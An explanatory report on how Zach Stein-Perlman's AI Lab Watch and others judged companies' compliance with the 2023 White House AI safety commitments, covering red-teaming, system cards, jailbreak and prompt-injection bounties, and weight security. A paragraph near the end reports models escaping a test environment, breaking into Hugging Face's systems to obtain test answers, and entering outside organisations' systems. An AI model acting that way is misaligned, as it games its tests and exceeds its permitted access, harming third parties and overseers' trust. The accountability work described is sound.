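# AI Lab Watch's tracking of the 2023 White House AI commitments

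## The 2023 White House commitments and the AI Lab Watch page

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on the safety and security of their systems and on public trust in them. Nine more companies signed up over the following year. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who ran the website AI Lab Watch, tracked whether the companies kept their commitments. In July 2024 he told the AI newsletter Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, and that some had fallen short. OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, did not cover flaws in its models, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself.

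A company can comply with the commitments and still do little because some are much less specific than others. The commitments explicitly mention tests for self-copying, so an outsider can notice when those tests are missing. The wording on bug bounties is so loose that, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, a programme with large gaps arguably still complies.

### What the companies promised

The full July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, each company promised to:

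1. Red-team its models, using both its own staff and outsiders. Red-teaming means having people try to make a model behave dangerously, in order to find its weaknesses. The areas to cover include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, bias, and self-replication, which is a model's ability to make working copies of itself.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. Such attempts include jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
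3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Build watermarks or similar tools so that people can tell when audio or images come from an AI system.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, the uses it suits and the results of safety tests. Developers usually call such a report a system card or model card.
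7. Give priority to research on the harm AI does to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Under the red-teaming commitment, companies also agreed to continue research on AI safety, including how models reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse. The commitment's title does not mention this research.

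Sixteen companies signed the commitments, in three groups. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers share safety information. On 12 September 2023, the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had also signed (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed on 26 July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

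The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks a promise, and nobody has the job of checking. The White House described the commitments as a first step and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the research blog of the AI policy institute GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien welcomed the announcement but thought it unclear how much voluntary promises could do without legislation behind them. They also wondered whether the commitments would lead to regulation or get in its way.

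A year later, opinions still differed. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, called the commitments a foundation for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad. Several people told Transformer that the commitments had been a good first step, quicker and more flexible than a law. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, saw the appearance of responsible development without much follow-through, and complained that companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did not think the world could rely on voluntary testing indefinitely.

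The commitments had no official monitor, so checking compliance was left to anyone who chose to do it, including Stein-Perlman. In 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani did so more formally, using 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments.

### Which models count

A company can break a promise about a model only if the promise applied to that model. The commitments include a scope clause that sets out which models they cover. The clause has two versions.

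The July 2023 version covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, requires only that a new model be more powerful than the best model the company itself has produced so far.

A hypothetical company's best language model in September 2023 is much weaker than GPT-4. Six months later, the company releases a model that beats its old one on every test but still trails GPT-4. The September clause covers the new model, so the company must red-team it, guard its weights before release, offer a reward to people who find weaknesses in it, and publish a report. The July clause requires none of this for the new model, because GPT-4 is already out and is stronger. The company would still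 have to keep the promises that do not depend on a particular model, such as sharing information and researching societal risks.

The September clause is usually the broader of the two. However, it refers to any model the company has produced, while the July examples are of released models. If a developer keeps its strongest model in-house and releases a somewhat weaker one that still outperforms everything on the market, the July wording covers that release but the September wording, read literally, does not.

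The September text also softens some duties. Companies need to cover the listed red-teaming areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the text allows for privacy law and existing contracts. A new opening passage says that companies play different roles in building AI and therefore have different responsibilities. Under these terms, a company that makes image generators, for example, could reasonably skip the chemical weapons tests.

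Neither version defines "current". If it means the date of signing, the threshold stays at its 2023 level, and almost any later model from a leading developer exceeds it. If it means the date of each new release, the threshold keeps rising, and a July signatory would have to red-team and report on a model only if it was more capable than every other model in the industry, which few are at release. The July clause lists models by name, which fits the first reading better.

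Stein-Perlman also seems to read the scope clause as setting a fixed threshold. His commitments page, the part of AI Lab Watch that collects companies' safety promises, quotes the September wording and adds that all relevant companies have since built more powerful models. On that reading, none of them can use the scope clause to avoid the commitments. The first seven companies signed the July wording, not the September wording he quotes, but if the threshold is fixed, the difference doesn't matter for any company whose models have surpassed GPT-4 and the other models listed.

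### How long the promises last

Both texts contain the same duration clause. Companies intend the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause sets no end date and does not tie the commitments to a particular president.

The commitments did not depend on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. They came before the order, and the White House described the order as building on them. The order placed some mandatory duties on developers, so it arguably replaced the commitments while it was in force. The administration evidently disagreed, since it accepted Apple's signature nine months after the order came out. Under the duration clause, the commitments would end when rules came into force, so rescinding the order did not end them.

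In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. His statement is good evidence that Anthropic considered its promise still in force after the change of government, but not evidence of what the other 15 signatories thought.

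The companies' commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The duration clause does not specify a country or level of government, so a company could try to argue that European or state law is enough. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that strong regulation was not under consideration in the United States. He thought the two main state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were too weak to change much, but he deferred to more hopeful experts and so counted the bills as good on balance. He also found that every leading US developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed or raised concerns about SB 1047, an earlier and tougher Californian bill, while Anthropic ended up neutral. Several companies were therefore working to delay the kind of regulation that their commitments were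 supposed to precede.

The US government was still relying on voluntary agreements in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others had agreed to a new framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. The framework's terms were not public, whereas the 2023 commitments were, which made a project like AI Lab Watch possible.

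### AI Lab Watch and its commitments page

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Stein-Perlman, although a friend did most of the web development. It started with no funding or institution behind it. According to the list of posts on Stein-Perlman's profile, it launched on 30 April 2024, and the post about the commitments page followed on 31 May 2024. He made it because he worried that powerful future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

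The best-known part of the site was a scorecard. Stein-Perlman listed actions AI companies could take to improve safety, used public information to judge whether they were taking them, and converted the results into percentage scores. He weighted each item by its importance and by how much it revealed about a company. He acknowledged that the weights and many of the scores were judgement calls, and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. In the site's last version, no company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its model weights and code against the most capable state hackers.

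When Stein-Perlman announced the commitments page, he said it had no connection with the scorecard. The scorecard measured companies against what he thought they should do, while the page listed what they had said they would do. A company could therefore keep all its White House promises and still score badly. This confused at least one early critic, who found it strange that Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment when it had signed up to red-teaming along with everyone else. But signing was only evidence that a company intended to act, and Stein-Perlman was scoring what he could see companies doing.

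The page covers the White House commitments most relevant to safety: red-teaming, safety research, information sharing, the security of model weights, bug bounties and public reporting. It omits watermarking and the promise to build AI for society's greatest challenges. This choice makes sense given his concern with extreme risks, but someone who cares mostly about fake images or discrimination will find less there than in the White House text.

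His judgements on particular companies appeared elsewhere, in the Transformer interview and in posts such as *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a collection of short notes. There he discussed OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI far smarter than people. He pointed out that the pledge was to the problem and not, as many thought, to the Superalignment team that worked on it, and that taken literally it did not oblige OpenAI to hand over anything until 2027. He still held that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team computing power or even a plan for getting some. He also distinguished letter from spirit in his verdict on the White House commitments.

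He described his work as both helping the companies improve and holding them accountable. When he announced the commitments page, he planned to keep it up to date, but in September 2025 a notice on the home page said that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or pass it on. The newsletter stopped the same month, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing, and his profile now describes the site as past work. His tracking does not cover models released after that date.

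### Why he wanted promises at all

Nobody can enforce these promises, and one critic of the scorecard argued at the launch that voluntary commitments are easy to break and should earn a company little credit. Stein-Perlman made the case for them in the AI Lab Watch post that introduced the page. He argued that a company that decides to do something good for safety should announce it and, where possible, show that it is doing it. In his view, the announcement draws attention to the idea, lets the company take credit, makes it more likely to follow through, and puts some pressure on its competitors to do the same. He also wanted companies to explain their plans for various situations, as long as they made clear which statements were plans and which were binding commitments.

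He also thought many promises should be conditional. A company that doubts AI is very dangerous will not agree to expensive precautions today, but it might agree to take them if certain warning signs appear. Other precautions cost a company a lot and achieve little if it acts alone. For those, he suggested that each company promise to act once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and explain what assurance it would accept.

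The White House commitments go some way towards this. The companies made them publicly, and seven companies did so on the same day, which reduces the risk of going first. But the commitments don't specify any warning signs. As Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023, companies agreed to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release them, or whether senior managers had to see the results first. A company could find a serious danger, report it, release the model anyway and still meet the red-teaming and reporting commitments.

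In May 2024 Stein-Perlman listed some promises that no company had yet made. One was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape. Another was any concrete commitment to use external auditors, for example to assess risks before a release. That would go further than external model evaluation, in which an outside organisation runs standardised tests for dangerous capabilities. He also wanted companies to promise never to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid staff to criticise their employer, and never to discourage people from publishing their concerns unless trade secrets or dangerous information were at stake.

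## Testing models and publishing the results

The red-teaming commitment is one of the most detailed of the eight. It covers every major public release of a new model within the scope clause. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to all five areas it lists, including self-replication. The weapons area includes whether a model makes weapons easier to design or obtain, and the cyberattack area includes whether it can help someone find and exploit software flaws.

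The commitment does not specify how many testers or hours are required, what results should worry a company, or when testing should happen. The introduction to the July 2023 White House text treats testing as part of a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but this is a statement of principle, not one of the eight promises. A company that finished its red-teaming a month after a release would go against the principle without clearly breaking the promise.

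The White House's September 2023 text makes an exception for areas not relevant to a model. This exception is little help to a company with a strong general-purpose model, because the company can hardly know that the model lacks a dangerous ability until someone has tested it. Microsoft and Meta signed the July version, so they cannot use the exception.

### Self-replication

Stein-Perlman found that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test whether a model could copy itself. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically, but said it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could count as a precursor. The article has no reply from Microsoft, so the finding about Microsoft rests on the lack of any public sign of such tests.

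OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, show how much hacking and self-replication differ as abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the cyber tests were 172 tasks from hacking contests that required the model to find hidden text in deliberately insecure systems. In one of the self-replication tests, the model got access to a cloud computing account and had to set up an open-source language model there to answer requests. This takes no hacking, since the model already has the account. GPT-4o managed some of the steps but completed none of the full self-replication tasks in 100 trials. The automatic marking wrongly passed a few attempts, including one in which GPT-4o had started the right kind of web server with no language model behind it.

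Meta's reply does not meet the wording of the commitment. Cyber capabilities and self-replication are separate items on the list, and if one set of tests counted for both, the self-replication item would add nothing. The reply is stronger as an argument about safety, because a model that cannot hack would struggle to steal its own weights from a well-guarded server. But Meta publishes Llama's weights, so making a copy takes only a download and a computer to run it on. Meta could still argue that "significant attention" does not require a dedicated test, but it would then need to explain why poor results on hacking tasks rule out self-replication, which the spokesperson's reply did not do.

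### Outside testers

In a post of 24 May 2024 on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman distinguished two very different kinds of outside testing, external red-teaming and external model evaluation. In red-teaming, a company usually gives several experts, such as bioengineers, access to a model, and each spends about 10 hours trying whatever might bring out dangerous behaviour. In model evaluation, a team that specialises in drawing out models' abilities runs a partly automated set of standard tests, which it has spent about 10,000 hours developing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is time spent with the model and the second is preparation. The team can run the same tests again on the next model.

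The White House commitments require only the red-teaming. A company that hires ten biologists for ten hours each has brought in independent experts on biological risk, so it keeps that part of its promise even if no evaluation organisation ever sees the model.

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to do more than this by giving evaluators a version of the model without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests, and ideally letting them train it further. If a team with that much access can't get the model to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably can't either. He then went through what each company said it was doing.

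Google DeepMind came closest, sharing Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro before release with outside groups, apparently including the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. The groups could not train the models further and saw only versions with safety training. Stein-Perlman's post originally omitted the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which he corrected after a reader, Mary Phuong, pointed it out. According to Google's technical report on that model, which he quoted in the comments, the testers had several weeks and could turn off the safety filters. Some wrote their own automatic tests, which makes the work look more like evaluation than ordinary red-teaming.

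He found that at the time neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was using external model evaluation before release. Anthropic had shared Claude 2 and OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with METR in the first half of 2023, but METR seemed to have had no special access since. METR did not want anyone to think it had audited either model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. Both companies did report external red-teaming. Anthropic's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI said it had done a lot for GPT-4.

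Meta also reported external red-teaming on these kinds of weapons and on explosives. Microsoft wrote that it was "building out" its capacity for external red-teaming, including on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Microsoft's evidence was the weakest of the five because it described work in progress and didn't include any finished tests.

The companies had some reasons to limit early access. Sharing a model before release makes leaks more likely, and Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter who knew about that work blamed much of the trouble on Anthropic's overhaul of its systems at the time and on changes in who the contacts were at both organisations. Those problems should be temporary. Another commenter had heard from someone at one of the companies that outside evaluators were slow and that its own staff were far better at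 drawing out a model's capabilities. That may well be true, but an outside evaluator that can publish its results also lets the public check the company's claims about itself.

### GPT-4o and the missing scores

Without published results, it is hard to tell good testing from bad. As Fergusson told Transformer, outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what the tests were for.

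The public reporting commitment is supposed to fix this. A company's report on a new model must include the results of adversarial testing and, under the red-teaming commitment, a description of its testing procedures. The commitment sets no deadline, and the company can withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 without such a report. In its announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI promised a system card later and said the model did not score above "Medium" risk in any of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The announcement did not give the level for each category.

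The four categories came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. OpenAI promised in it to keep a scorecard showing the risk in each category before and after safety measures, and to release only models that scored medium or below with those measures in place. OpenAI called the framework one more way of meeting its July 2023 commitments, but the White House text does not mention scorecards or risk levels. OpenAI therefore broke a promise in its own framework by leaving out the scores, while the White House commitment applied to the missing report.

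In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests so that the company could keep to its launch date. The article, which the Sun Journal also carried, cited three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. A member of its preparedness team confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. He also said the company had planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners and had tested extensively, inside and outside the company, to comply with the White House commitments.

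Stein-Perlman did not think the rush was necessarily a serious problem. He wrote that a company could safely skip tests on the final model if it had tested a recent version and left a large enough margin for error. But he read OpenAI's framework as relying on tests of the final model. He later added that its wording might be ambiguous. He was more concerned that OpenAI had published neither the scorecard nor its evaluations, and he noted that it had also promised the White House that it would publish the evaluations.

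In late July OpenAI added a risk scorecard to the announcement. The scorecard was dated 8 May 2024 and gave only an overall rating of medium. Stein-Perlman objected that the framework called for a rating in each category. He wrote that it would probably have been fine if OpenAI had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. In his view, the company was instead taking credit for following the framework while ignoring the parts it had not carried out.

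OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the release, and rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model from early March to late June. This testing continued for about six weeks after the launch, but the later rounds focused mainly on the new voice features, which OpenAI had held back.

The card contained most of what Stein-Perlman had asked for, and he welcomed it in a post titled *GPT-4o System Card*, though he found it slightly lacking in detail about the evaluations. The testing organisations METR and Apollo Research had also examined the model, but only after its release. He called this better than nothing but said testing before deployment would be much better.

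OpenAI kept its reporting promise to the White House, at least as written, but people could use GPT-4o for almost three months before they could read its test results. The company's own rules are now stricter on this point. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI renamed the scorecard "Capabilities Reports" and said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier release.

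### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was shorter, but the company said less at the launch. It made the model available for free on 25 March 2025, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

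Google gave two explanations. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". That defence is weak, because the commitment covers public releases with no exception for experimental ones, and anyone could use this model. Google also said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", as Fortune reported, so it would be covered even under a narrow reading of the scope clause.

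Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, the company said that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon and that a full technical report would follow once the 2.5 models were generally available. The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called the card "meager" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). He thought the lack of detailed red-teaming results suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests. He said Google might instead now be holding back results until a model was available to all its users.

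The missing results are a stronger reason for complaint than the 22 days. The commitment sets no deadline, but it says a report should include the results of adversarial testing. If Google had finished the tests, as it said, it could have reported at least an outline of the results.

The dispute went on for months, and in August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was among the testers of Gemini 2.5.

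### Reports that explain too little

By June 2025 Stein-Perlman was also criticising the reports that companies did publish. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave test results without explaining why they meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its high-risk threshold, and did not say what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of weapons-related knowledge without comparing them with human scores.

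He also thought that companies often underestimated their models by testing them badly. A model may lack a tool it needs, or get only one attempt where a real user would try several times. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman wrote that the model still wasn't dangerous, but that Meta's tests had not shown this. This also weakens Meta's earlier answer on self-replication, which relied on its cyber tests to give a warning.

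None of this puts OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic in breach of the reporting commitment, which requires companies to publish their evaluations but not to justify their conclusions. Meta and Amazon are in a worse position. Stein-Perlman noted that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks, and Amazon said it had done a little red-teaming of its Nova models, but neither had shared the results. The exception for irresponsible disclosures might cover the details of a weapons test, but it is hard to see how it could cover every result. Withholding results also makes it harder for companies to get credit in outside audits such as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues, which scored red-teaming and the other promises on public disclosures.

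Stein-Perlman was not sure how useful better reports would be. In the comments, he wrote that good evaluations were better than nothing, but that he did not expect the results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much.

### Government testing in 2026

The voluntary framework that the US government discussed with companies in August 2026 goes further than the red-teaming commitment in one respect, because it would let an outside body test models before release. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the framework stems from an executive order of 2 June and would give the government up to 30 days to test the most advanced models before release. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had told the companies the framework would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap because a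 developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The framework does little for public reporting. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that the government's evaluations are not public either, so outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are. Because the framework is voluntary and not regulation, signatories that take part would still have to publish their own reports under the 2023 commitments.

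By then, testing itself had also caused harm. In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a closed test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained the solutions to the test. Days later Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The 2023 commitments require companies to examine cyber capabilities and the use of tools, but do not require them to keep a model isolated during testing.

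## Bug bounties, security, information sharing and watermarking

The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report a model's flaws, because red-teaming finds only some of them. Under the White House text, each company can do this by setting up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or by including AI systems in a bug bounty it already runs.

These options could lead to very different programmes. The first clearly covers unsafe behaviour, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent. The second doesn't specify which flaws a company must pay for, so a company with an ordinary software bounty could add its chatbot to the list of products, pay people who find a way into other users' accounts, and pay nothing for reports of dangerous answers.

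### OpenAI's bounty and the wording of the promise

OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023, three months before the commitments, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported that the rules excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI explained that safety problems often need substantial research and are not separate bugs it can fix directly. It asked people to report them through a form instead.

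Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had fallen short because of this exclusion. He told Transformer that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment, although their bounties excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks or getting a model to help with misuse.

He also said that a bounty that excludes many problems with models arguably complies, so it is not obvious why OpenAI's failed. One possible reason is that OpenAI excluded nearly all problems with its models, not just many. On this view, a flaw in ChatGPT's login page is an ordinary software bug, and a bounty that pays only for such bugs doesn't really include the AI. The commitment's opening lines support this reading because they are about weaknesses that remain after red-teaming, and red-teamers look for dangerous behaviour in models.

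But ChatGPT is an AI system in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI's bounty included it. Read literally, the second option requires only that. OpenAI therefore has a good defence, much the same one Stein-Perlman allowed the other three companies. His remark about arguable compliance fits the text better than his verdict on OpenAI does.

His description of the programme was accurate, though. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2023 OpenAI source, credited OpenAI with expanding its bounty to cover "model issues". That claim is hard to reconcile with the programme's April 2023 rules, or with OpenAI's decision in 2026 to open a separate programme for safety problems that did not count as security vulnerabilities.

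In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) judged the whole group more harshly, writing in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few signatories had kept the promise. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research, and leading developers' terms of service prohibited it. Researchers who tested a model's safeguards risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Klyman et al. wanted a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for good-faith research. The commitment doesn't mention one, but rewards are a weak incentive if researchers can be banned for trying to earn them.

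### Who pays for jailbreaks

Anthropic went further than the other signatories. In August 2024, the month after Stein-Perlman's findings appeared, it offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. The top reward rose to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. These programmes satisfy the commitment's first option because they pay people for finding unsafe behaviour. Only people Anthropic has accepted can take part, and the current programme requires a non-disclosure agreement.

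In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, compared the bounties of seven developers. Of the four White House signatories among them, only Anthropic paid for jailbreaks:

| Signatory | What the 2025 comparison found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in a high-risk area |
| Google DeepMind | Rewards for some attacks on models, such as stealing a model or extracting its training data, but not for jailbreaks |
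| Meta | Rewards only for privacy and security problems, including extraction of training data |
| OpenAI | Early access to new models for selected safety researchers, with no payments announced |

Google's exclusions broadened over time. Under the criteria in Google (2023), published that October, Google would not pay for a harmful answer if the same information was already online, a reasonable limit since such an answer adds little danger. In October 2025 Google opened a dedicated AI bounty with rewards of up to $30,000, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported. The new programme excluded jailbreaks and alignment problems altogether, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It also excluded prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, although Google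 pays if an attack makes its AI take a clearly harmful action.

Google argued that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", much the same reason OpenAI gave in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagreed in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), writing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the feedback tools Google recommends instead of a bounty, and found no way to describe how a jailbreak worked and no guarantee of a reply. Both have an interest, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. But Anthropic's willingness to pay for jailbreak reports is some evidence that a company can use them.

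Microsoft has a bug bounty for its Copilot assistant, but under its terms, prompt injections that affect only the attacker typically earn nothing. Someone who got dangerous advice from Copilot in their own chat would probably not be paid, even if another person could use the same trick to plan an attack.

The remaining signatories offered less, judging by what Wang and colleagues found in company documents up to the end of 2024. Amazon and Adobe had added generative AI to existing bounties, and Inflection ran a closed pilot. Cohere had an invitation-only programme but disclosed little about it. Apple's bounty covered the computing system behind its AI features but not the AI itself. Salesforce did not specify whether its bounty included its AI systems, and Palantir's did not mention AI. Scale AI offered prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, but not for reporting weaknesses in its own systems.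 Wang and colleagues found no bounty at IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI.

### OpenAI's safety bounty of 2026

OpenAI moved closer to the commitment's first option on 25 March 2026, when it announced rewards for finding safety problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026). Most of the programme concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. A researcher can earn a reward for showing that hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a user's private information, as long as the attack works at least half the time.

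General jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons. It may also pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI excluded problems with its models is therefore out of date. However, OpenAI now has the same gap he found at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

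The 2026 forum post criticised how little the new programme had paid. The programme had rewarded six reports, and payments over the previous three months averaged $250, the minimum. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, but it had been running for almost three years. The post dates the safety programme to July 2025, while OpenAI announced it as new in March 2026, so the six rewards may represent only a few months. The post says the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but does not rule out that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was rejecting reports to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why.

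The post also objected to the 50% rule because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. The rule applies to attacks on agents, so it would not affect most requests for weapons instructions, which are out of scope anyway. But an agent that leaks someone's bank details one time in five is still dangerous.

Access is a problem even where companies pay for jailbreaks. One OpenAI campaign on biological risk offered $25,000 but covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop and lasted about three months. Applicants needed experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave objected that participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes could not discuss their findings without permission, and that the companies graded submissions by unpublished criteria. A company has reason to judge itself leniently, because each serious jailbreak it confirms makes its safeguards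 look worse.

The most open channel they found is Anthropic's, which accepts reports of jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks but pays nothing for them. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and warn other developers. They thought Anthropic had opened the channel because of outside pressure, after a reported cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model. The channel does more for disclosure than many bounties, but it would not count towards the White House commitment, which calls for bounties, contests or prizes.

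### Guarding model weights

The weight-security commitment applies to unreleased models within the scope clause. For these, each company promised to:

- limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it;
- set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to copy the weights;
- store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

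The text sets a benchmark only for the insider programme, which should be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. Because this standard is relative, a company with poor security throughout could argue that it treats its weights no worse than its other secrets, although the requirement that the programme be "robust" would weaken that argument. For Meta, which publishes Llama's weights, the promise matters only until their release.

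Outsiders can rarely check these security measures. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but testing the security of a company's servers requires permission. The evidence consists of access records, internal alerts and staff procedures. The commitment does not require companies to publish these, and publishing them in detail could help a thief. Even a theft might go unnoticed, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

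Instead, the public has the companies' own descriptions. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic described an insider-risk programme and controls that require two people to approve an action. OpenAI wrote about secure research environments and a service that manages access to weights. Microsoft said it logged access requests to look for anything unusual. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to clients without clearly disclosing whether they protected their own models the same way.

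A published policy is some evidence that a company takes the promise seriously, but it does not show whether staff follow it. Silence is even weaker evidence, since a company may have good security and prefer not to discuss it. Wang and colleagues accepted that full openness could undermine security, but pointed out that at least one company had disclosed something about each of the three measures, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

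### Joining a forum and sharing information

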